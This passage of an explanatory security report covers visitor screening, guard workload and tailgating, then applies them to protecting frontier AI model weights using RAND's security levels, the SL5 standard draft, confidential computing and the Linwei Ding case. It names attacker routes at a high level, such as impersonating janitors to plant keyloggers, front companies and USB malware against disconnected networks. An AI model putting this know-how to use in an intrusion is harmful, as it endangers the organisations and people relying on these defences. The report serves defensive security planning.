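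Guards also need clear authority to refuse senior people. The Interagency Security Committee recommends that exceptions to screening, such as those for police officers or dignitaries, be approved in writing and available to checkpoint staff. A guard facing an impatient vice president can then check a list instead of guessing whether they will be fired for refusing. The chief executive can help by stating in writing that guards may refuse anyone, and by waiting for a temporary pass after forgetting a badge. Otherwise guards may reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't apply to people who seem important, who could include an intruder.

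### Instructions, workload and rotation for guards

Guards need instructions for when the normal procedure fails. These should set out how long a visitor waits if the host doesn't answer the phone, whom the guard calls next, and that the visitor can't enter in the meantime. Under the British government guidance *Access control*, only the manager of the access system or a deputy should normally issue passes. Outside office hours, a security supervisor may issue a temporary one, but only by exception, for a limited time, and with an escort for the visitor.

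Workload affects whether guards follow these instructions. In its guidance on motivating guards, based on interviews and consultation at more than 15 British infrastructure sites, NPSA warns that long inactivity can cause boredom and sustained high activity can lead to errors. A reception desk can produce both problems in a day, with a rush at nine in the morning and almost nobody at three in the afternoon. NPSA also notes that guards can be unclear about current procedures and may feel undervalued.

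A second person at the desk during the morning rush would reduce the temptation to skip calls. Rotating guards between the desk, the cameras and patrols may relieve boredom, but a guard who knows the regular contractors can spot an unfamiliar one more easily. IFSEC Global, a trade outlet, reports industry guidance that shifts shouldn't exceed 12 hours, or 13 in an emergency. Twelve hours is still a long time to stay alert, so shorter shifts are better.

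### What official documents require

The official documents differ in how binding they are.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, SP 800-53 | Control catalog that US federal agencies must use for their information systems | Verify authorization before entry, keep access logs and visitor records, and escort visitors in circumstances the organization defines |
| Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024) | Mandatory standard for nonmilitary federal buildings | Assess risks, choose countermeasures, document any risk the agency accepts, and measure performance |
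| Interagency Security Committee, access control guidance | Best practice | Match identities to lists, set escort levels, and put screening exceptions in writing |
| NPSA, access system guide | Advice | Require a host, an appointment and an identity check for visitors, and verify contractors' employers |

NIST's physical access controls leave many decisions to the organization. One control requires escorts for visitors, but the organization decides when. Two agencies could both comply while one escorts every visitor and the other escorts only those who enter the server room. Vestibules and the requirement for two forms of identification are "enhancements", which an organization can add to the basic controls. NIST finalized the latest release, 5.2.0, in August 2025. The new and revised controls it announced concern system acquisition and integrity, not physical access.

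The Interagency Security Committee's standard is mandatory, but its public text mostly explains how to make security decisions. The detailed countermeasures are in an appendix that only government users with a need to know can request. If an agency provides less protection than its risk assessment calls for, it must record why and what alternatives it considered. It may use temporary measures, such as having guards check badges by eye until an electronic system arrives, but it needs a plan to replace them. Agencies don't always comply, as the veterans' hospitals showed.

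These requirements aren't evidence that the procedures work. The standard suggests that a manager might test countermeasures against a goal of 99 percent effectiveness, but that example is about whether they are working properly. Someone could still follow an employee closely through a door whose lock engages 99 times in 100.

The available evidence on visitor procedures comes mostly from cases where they weren't used. A phone call to the right agency would plausibly have stopped many of the GAO testers who posed as police officers in 2000, but no guard made the call, so the tests can't show how well calling works. A better experiment would send testers with the same cover story to buildings where receptionists are supposed to call the host and to buildings where they aren't, and compare the success rates per attempt. It would also need to record how often receptionists made the call, because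 the results couldn't otherwise distinguish a good procedure that they skip from a bad one.

### Costs and exceptions

Checking visitors at the desk creates queues. If 30 of the example building's visitors arrive between 8:45 and 9:15 and one receptionist needs three minutes for each, the work takes 90 minutes and the last visitor waits about an hour. If hosts have completed most of the checks the day before and the desk needs only one minute per visitor, the desk work takes 30 minutes and the queue almost disappears. Hosts still spend time on the checks, but visitors don't have to wait while they do them.

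Escorts cost much more. If 20 contractors a day each stay for three hours and have their own escort, the company needs 60 hours of escorting, or more than seven full-time employees. One escort could watch three contractors in the same room, cutting the total to 20 hours, but couldn't watch three on different floors. The Interagency Security Committee leaves the ratio of visitors to escorts to each building. If a company requires one escort per visitor without providing the staff, employees will probably leave contractors alone.

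Pressure like this leads staff to make exceptions. An executive brings a guest in without registering them, or a contractor arrives before the host has confirmed the job. The receptionist lets them in, nothing bad happens, and the next exception seems more reasonable. Eventually unregistered visitors become routine, and an intruder no longer stands out.

Staff also can't check exceptions as carefully when there are more of them. If 1 percent of the building's 25,000 annual visitors arrive unregistered, the desk can spend ten minutes on each for about 42 hours of work a year. If 30 percent arrive unregistered, ten minutes each takes 1,250 hours. The receptionist will have to hurry, and an intruder will be harder to spot among 7,500 people with excuses than among 250.

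Testers already pose as people who fit common exceptions. ISACA lists inspectors, cleaners and IT contractors who claim to have come for a late-night emergency. Banning every exception would be impractical because buildings do have emergencies and inspectors do arrive unannounced, so each common exception needs its own procedure.

For an urgent repair, the guard can call an on-duty manager, who contacts the supplier using the company's list. For maintenance staff who come with little or no notice, NIST allows temporary credentials that are valid for one visit or a very limited period. It also recommends escorting fire inspectors where a building's systems hold sensitive information. A fire crew responding to an alarm shouldn't have to wait for a host, but the guard can check the building's own panel to see whether an alarm has gone off. After the emergency, staff can check that everyone who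 entered has left.

The company should also count its exceptions and record who approved each one. If one department regularly brings in unregistered contractors, its manager can fix the cause, perhaps by letting trusted suppliers book repairs that a host then confirms. Standing exceptions should have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing them.

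## What does this mean for facilities that hold frontier model weights?

An intruder in an AI company's lobby is still far from copying a model's weights. Most weights are in data centers, and copying them requires reaching particular machines, having the right permissions and moving a very large file. The same intruder could much more easily learn the company's research ideas, which employees discuss aloud and leave visible on screens.

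There appears to be no publicly known case of someone stealing frontier weights by following an employee inside or lying to a guard. Facilities that hold weights still need strong entry controls, because foreign governments may want the weights and have the resources to send people to the site as well as hack in remotely.

### What an intruder could reach

Suppose the company in the example building has developed a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any in existence. The company's 500 employees work in the building, and the weights are on servers in a data center elsewhere. An intruder who got past the office's badge door could read screens and papers, overhear conversations or take an unattended laptop. In the data center's server room, they would be next to the machines that store and run the model, but would learn little about the researchers' plans.

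This division holds only if the company keeps its weights out of the office. According to *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still had weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. An intruder who stole one of those laptops could get the model. RAND (2024) defines five security levels, and from the second (SL2) upward, weights may be stored only on servers.

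An office intruder might still try to reach those servers through an employee's computer. RAND's recommendations for SL3 would allow only 20 people to copy the weights. In a company of 500, a computer chosen at random would have a 4 percent chance of belonging to one of them. Even those 20 would need approval from several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy.

However, an intruder doesn't have to complete the theft in one visit. RAND warns that someone who reaches a computer can leave a device that records passwords when the owner next logs in, so encrypting the data isn't enough. Attackers once posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed such devices, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. As in the Barclays theft, the crime began inside the building and continued over the network. A company that finds a stranger in its offices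 should therefore inspect the equipment nearby, even if nothing is missing.

### Research ideas are easier to carry out

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are valuable because, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who stole a year's worth of that progress could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

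Ideas are much easier to steal than weights. A thief needs to move terabytes of data to copy a frontier model, but can remember an idea after seeing it on a screen. The technical limits that slow the copying of weights would not prevent this.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods an attacker could use. Six apply only to ideas, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of employees in conversation. Others, such as walking up to a machine or removing a device, also apply to weights. A stranger who gets into the office by deception could use any of these methods without touching a server.

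Someone may be able to get a company's secrets without entering its office, though. The experts who took part in the study considered human intelligence (getting secrets from people) the biggest threat, and worried about employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and while traveling, where physical security is weaker.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalization, which means sharing each sensitive idea only with the people who need it. This also limits the damage if an intruder gets in. If each team at the example company knows only its own project, a stranger who overhears one team learns about only that project. At the third of their five levels, the company would also stop outsiders from seeing in through the windows and have employees clear their desks in sensitive areas.

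The higher levels are much more intrusive. The fourth includes searching people as they leave secure workspaces, and the fifth includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These measures would make it harder to recruit researchers and harder for them to work together, so a company might reasonably protect its weights to a higher level than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly allow for this.

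### What RAND means by physical access

RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Seven of the vectors are kinds of unauthorized physical access, and five are kinds of human intelligence. Some of the names are misleading for readers interested in tailgating and pretexting.

| RAND's attack vector | What it covers | Connection to entry by deception |
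|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Reaching a machine through a false story, impersonation, a service job or a break-in | Covers pretexting, and is the natural place for tailgating and piggybacking |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | Hacking or disabling digital locks, alarms and cameras | None, since it defeats the equipment rather than a person |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | Reaching a work device at a home, hotel or airport | Can involve a false story, but avoids the company's building |
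| Candidate placement | Training an agent who then gets a job at the company | The agent deceives the recruiters and then has a genuine badge |
| Organizationally approved access | Cooperation from some or all of the company's leaders | None, since the company itself allows the access |

The last two would work even if the front desk made no mistakes. If a receptionist called the personnel department about a planted employee, the department would correctly confirm that the person works there.

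The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for different kinds of attackers, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND asked them to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, to count an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, and to consider whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk. The scores are therefore not success rates for AI companies, and a high score for direct physical access would be weak evidence that a stranger could walk out of a guarded data center with a model.

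The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views on physical access and human intelligence varied widely. RAND suggests that academics study such methods less, or that fewer attackers use them. Good experiments on entry by deception are indeed scarce.

### Entry measures at each security level

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which give rough budgets and team sizes for the attackers. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also does everything in the rows above.

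| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | Main measures against unauthorized entry |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Keep weights mainly in cloud providers' guarded data centers |
| SL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Admit only authorized people to data centers, log visitors, and protect offices with guards, cameras and alarms |
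| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Put two locked or staffed entry points on every route to the machines, search for intruders, and test physical security |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Guard every route with people and digital systems, log all access, and ban digital devices nearby |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Use several armed guards at all times, and let nobody work with the system alone |

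The SL5 row is less certain than the others because RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim that such a system would stop most of these attacks.

At SL2, office security means guards, cameras, alarms and company-controlled ID readers at the entrances to secure areas. The company or its landlord can manage the guards and cameras. A company that keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets the requirement for a guarded data center. SL2 does not aim to stop insiders, so it offers no assurance against an employee who brings in an accomplice.

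The SL3 rule about two entry points clearly improves on a single badge door, but its value depends on how people get through them. In the example building, the badge door and the door to the restricted room would count as two locked entry points. An employee walking from the lobby to the restricted room could inattentively let a stranger follow them through both. Because one person's mistake would open both doors, the second adds less protection than it appears to on the floor plan.

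SL3 also calls for frequent searches for intruders, for example every hour. If guards search a room every hour on the hour, an intruder who arrives at a random time and stays 20 minutes has a one in three chance of being there during a search. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid every search, so irregular times would be better. RAND suggests a separate, more careful search for unauthorized devices about once a month, which could find something an intruder left behind.

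Physical penetration tests also first appear at SL3. RAND doesn't set a passing score or say how many attempts the testers should make. As the commercial tests showed, both choices can greatly change the result. A company could satisfy the wording with a single attempt at the front door and learn little about its other entrances.

At SL4, no one can reach the protected machines alone or in a pair without further approval. The company records each entry in a visitor logbook and in the security system. It also bans laptops, phones and USB sticks near the machines, so someone posing as a technician would have trouble bringing in equipment or taking data away. Testers at this level must have experience with foreign intelligence services.

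SL5 requires other trusted staff to be present whenever anyone, including authorized staff, works with the system. This is stricter than escorting visitors because it also applies to the employees who would normally escort them. It protects against both a fake technician who has fooled the guards and a real engineer who has taken a bribe.

RAND based these measures on expert judgment and presents them as a starting point rather than a standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some argued that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others argued that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable governments. Nobody has published tests showing how many intruders each level stops.

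### How much protection do extra layers add?

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence matters because it affects how many intruders get past every layer. Suppose the example building's receptionist lets in half of all intruders, and an employee near the restricted room also fails to stop half. If the two decisions are unrelated, 25 percent of intruders will get past both.

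The receptionist's and the employee's failures are probably related, because the receptionist gives each visitor a pass and the employee is less likely to question someone wearing one. If the receptionist admits half of all intruders and the employee fails to stop 80 percent of those, 40 percent will get past both (0.5 × 0.8). Adding more checks widens the gap between the actual rate and the rate calculated as if the failures were unrelated.

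| Number of checks | Intruders who pass if each check independently passes half | Intruders who pass if each later check passes 80% of those already admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 6% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% |

With eight checks, the related failures let in about 27 times as many intruders as the independent ones.

Testing each check separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose the employee fails to stop 80 percent of intruders who have a visitor's pass and 20 percent of those who don't. If half the testers carry a pass, the employee will fail to stop half of all testers, the same as in the independent case. To find out how the checks work together, the company has to send the same tester to the receptionist and then on to the employee.

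RAND avoids this calculation by using a stricter definition, under which a layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would remain secure if all the others failed. Testers examine each layer on its own, and RAND treats a failure in any one as a failure of the whole system. Neither the receptionist nor the employee would count as a layer by that standard.

Security layers are more likely to be independent if they fail for different reasons. A good cover story might fool a receptionist, a guard and an engineer, but it doesn't change how much data a cable can carry. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, sending out a full copy would take 20 years.

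The real margin may be much smaller. Because a compressed copy or part of a model might still be useful, RAND recommends assuming the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. An attacker could send that much in two years. Some of RAND's experts also thought such limits were ineffective or would seriously interfere with legitimate work. A limit on data sent over cables can't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so the company still needs guards and a ban on such devices.

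### Newer designs and standards

The most detailed rules for doors come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. It divides facilities into "Red Zones", which have network access to protected information, and "Black Zones", which don't.

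Every entrance to a Red Zone would have a vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors to detect a second person, and would require at least two authentication factors. Thiergart and colleagues intend these vestibules to stop tailgating and keep employees from sharing cards. Red Zones would normally have no windows. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its secrets, whereas many exit alarms in the airport tests got no response.

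A vestibule offers no way to check whether a contractor's story is true, so the draft also restricts who may enter. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may go in without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort from someone with the top clearance. A three-hour repair by an outside technician therefore takes at least six hours of top-clearance employees' time.

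The same rules would apply to any office connected to the protected network. Otherwise, a company could guard its data center well but let researchers connect to it from an ordinary office. Covering these offices would make the standard expensive, since each would need vestibules, alarms and cleared staff.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the clearances are limited because private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. Their draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough. A foreign agent who passes the vetting would walk through the vestibule like any other employee. The two-person requirement helps because the agent would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

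In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It is now more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for these sites that uses one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access, and says that companies could build them now with proven technology. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its restrictions would be impractical for many other uses.

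Limiting who may enter will probably make repairs and upgrades harder, because a broken machine may have to wait longer for someone with permission to fix it. RAND's 2024 report already accepted this trade-off at SL5, where a company would leave a system down rather than break a security rule to repair it.

US government standards are less advanced. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), covers only the computers and leaves the site perimeter, building and personnel to a related project. NIST (2026) scheduled talks for its July workshop on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data center security, so more detailed rules may follow.

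### Data centers that companies share

Many companies rent space in a data center instead of owning one. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, landlords rarely say who else is on the floor. Another tenant's technician has a genuine reason to be in the building and may have a working badge. Even if the landlord's front desk verifies both, that check doesn't protect the AI company's machines.

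An AI company in a shared building therefore needs its own locked area and its own list of who may enter. RAND's security levels call for increasing separation. SL3 calls for keeping the weights on machines that the company doesn't share with others, and SL4 calls for keeping its hardware in a separate room. SL3 also makes the AI company or a high-end security service, rather than the building's owner, responsible for physical security.

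Lawfare also describes a January 2025 rule that restricted where companies could store weights and required them to use separate servers from other companies, but it says the US government then lost interest in the issue. Companies that rent space may have to negotiate such protections themselves, and they may have little leverage because so little space is vacant.

### What AI companies disclose

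Outsiders can't easily evaluate an AI company's public promise of strong physical security without details of its defenses or independent test results. RAND acknowledges that companies can't responsibly publish all of those details, since a full account would help an attacker.

There is some evidence that the companies take the problem seriously. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft. The three didn't necessarily endorse the draft, and their help doesn't show that their employers have adopted any of its rules.

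Anthropic has also published a paper on confidential computing with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. This technology isolates a model inside the hardware so that even the people who operate the servers can't read it. The paper lists restricted operator access among the guarantees a service provider should give. If the technology worked perfectly, someone posing as a technician who reached the right server would find only encrypted data.

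Confidential computing doesn't yet remove the need for guards. RAND's experts considered it one of the most promising next steps for protecting weights, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial chips still exclude such attacks. Until that changes, the protection confidential computing offers depends partly on keeping strangers away from the hardware.

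### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows why even a complete entry log can be misleading. In 2024, US prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data center software. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in December 2023, which made it look as if Ding was working there when he was in China.

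If the allegation is correct, this was the "buddy badging" described earlier. At an AI company, a false attendance record could hide a security threat as well as an absence.

A second authentication factor, such as a fingerprint, would make this harder. A company can also compare the badge log with other records. If an employee's badge opens a door in California an hour after the employee logs in from Beijing, at least one of the records is suspect. Camera footage of the entrance could then show whether the employee was there.

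Prosecutors alleged, however, that Ding took the secrets by uploading files from Google's network to a personal account, not by using the badge. The files didn't include model weights, but the case illustrates how an insider can steal valuable information without deceiving anyone at a door.

### Entering, hacking or recruiting?

The known leaks of major models appear to have come from people with legitimate access rather than intruders. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

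Entering a building is probably a minor route to the weights. A hacker in another country can attack many companies and fail repeatedly without risking arrest. RAND notes that physical attackers are more likely to get caught and often face heavier punishment. An attacker who wants someone inside can recruit an employee, who already has a badge, a login and a plausible reason to be near the machines. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

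A government may see these risks differently. RAND argues that if a site is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals and face almost no risk itself. Governments also have the patience to prepare a convincing story. RAND cites a news report that the operation behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz nuclear site. A front company can get past even a receptionist who verifies every contractor, because it is itself the supplier on file and will confirm the visit.

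RAND also reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved some physical element. Intruders may have caused a smaller share, since the category could include lost or stolen devices, and RAND warns that the source may define "physical" differently. Most of those breaches also presumably didn't involve foreign governments or well-guarded data centers.

Better defenses against hacking could make physical entry more attractive. If a company disconnects the machines that hold its weights from outside networks, as RAND proposes for SL5, a hacker can no longer reach them directly over the internet, so a person or device has to carry the attack inside. An employee who unknowingly brings in an infected USB device can do this in place of an intruder. RAND cites a count of 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks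 over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of governments.

To get weights from a well-guarded data center, an attacker would probably do better to recruit an employee or compromise a supplier than to send a stranger with a cover story, because those routes avoid more of the checks. An ordinary office is a more promising target for a stranger, because it has weaker doors and contains ideas, devices and logins. This depends on the company's other defenses. RAND stresses that heavy investment against hacking doesn't make up for weak physical security, so if a company guards its server room poorly, physical entry could be the easiest way to reach the weights.

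The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced government attacks they knew of had never become public, and a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers the data centers likely targets for China and Russia and says they are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both governments and sophisticated insiders among the threats to plan for. Both publications assess who might attack, but neither shows how often anyone has tried to get in through the front door.
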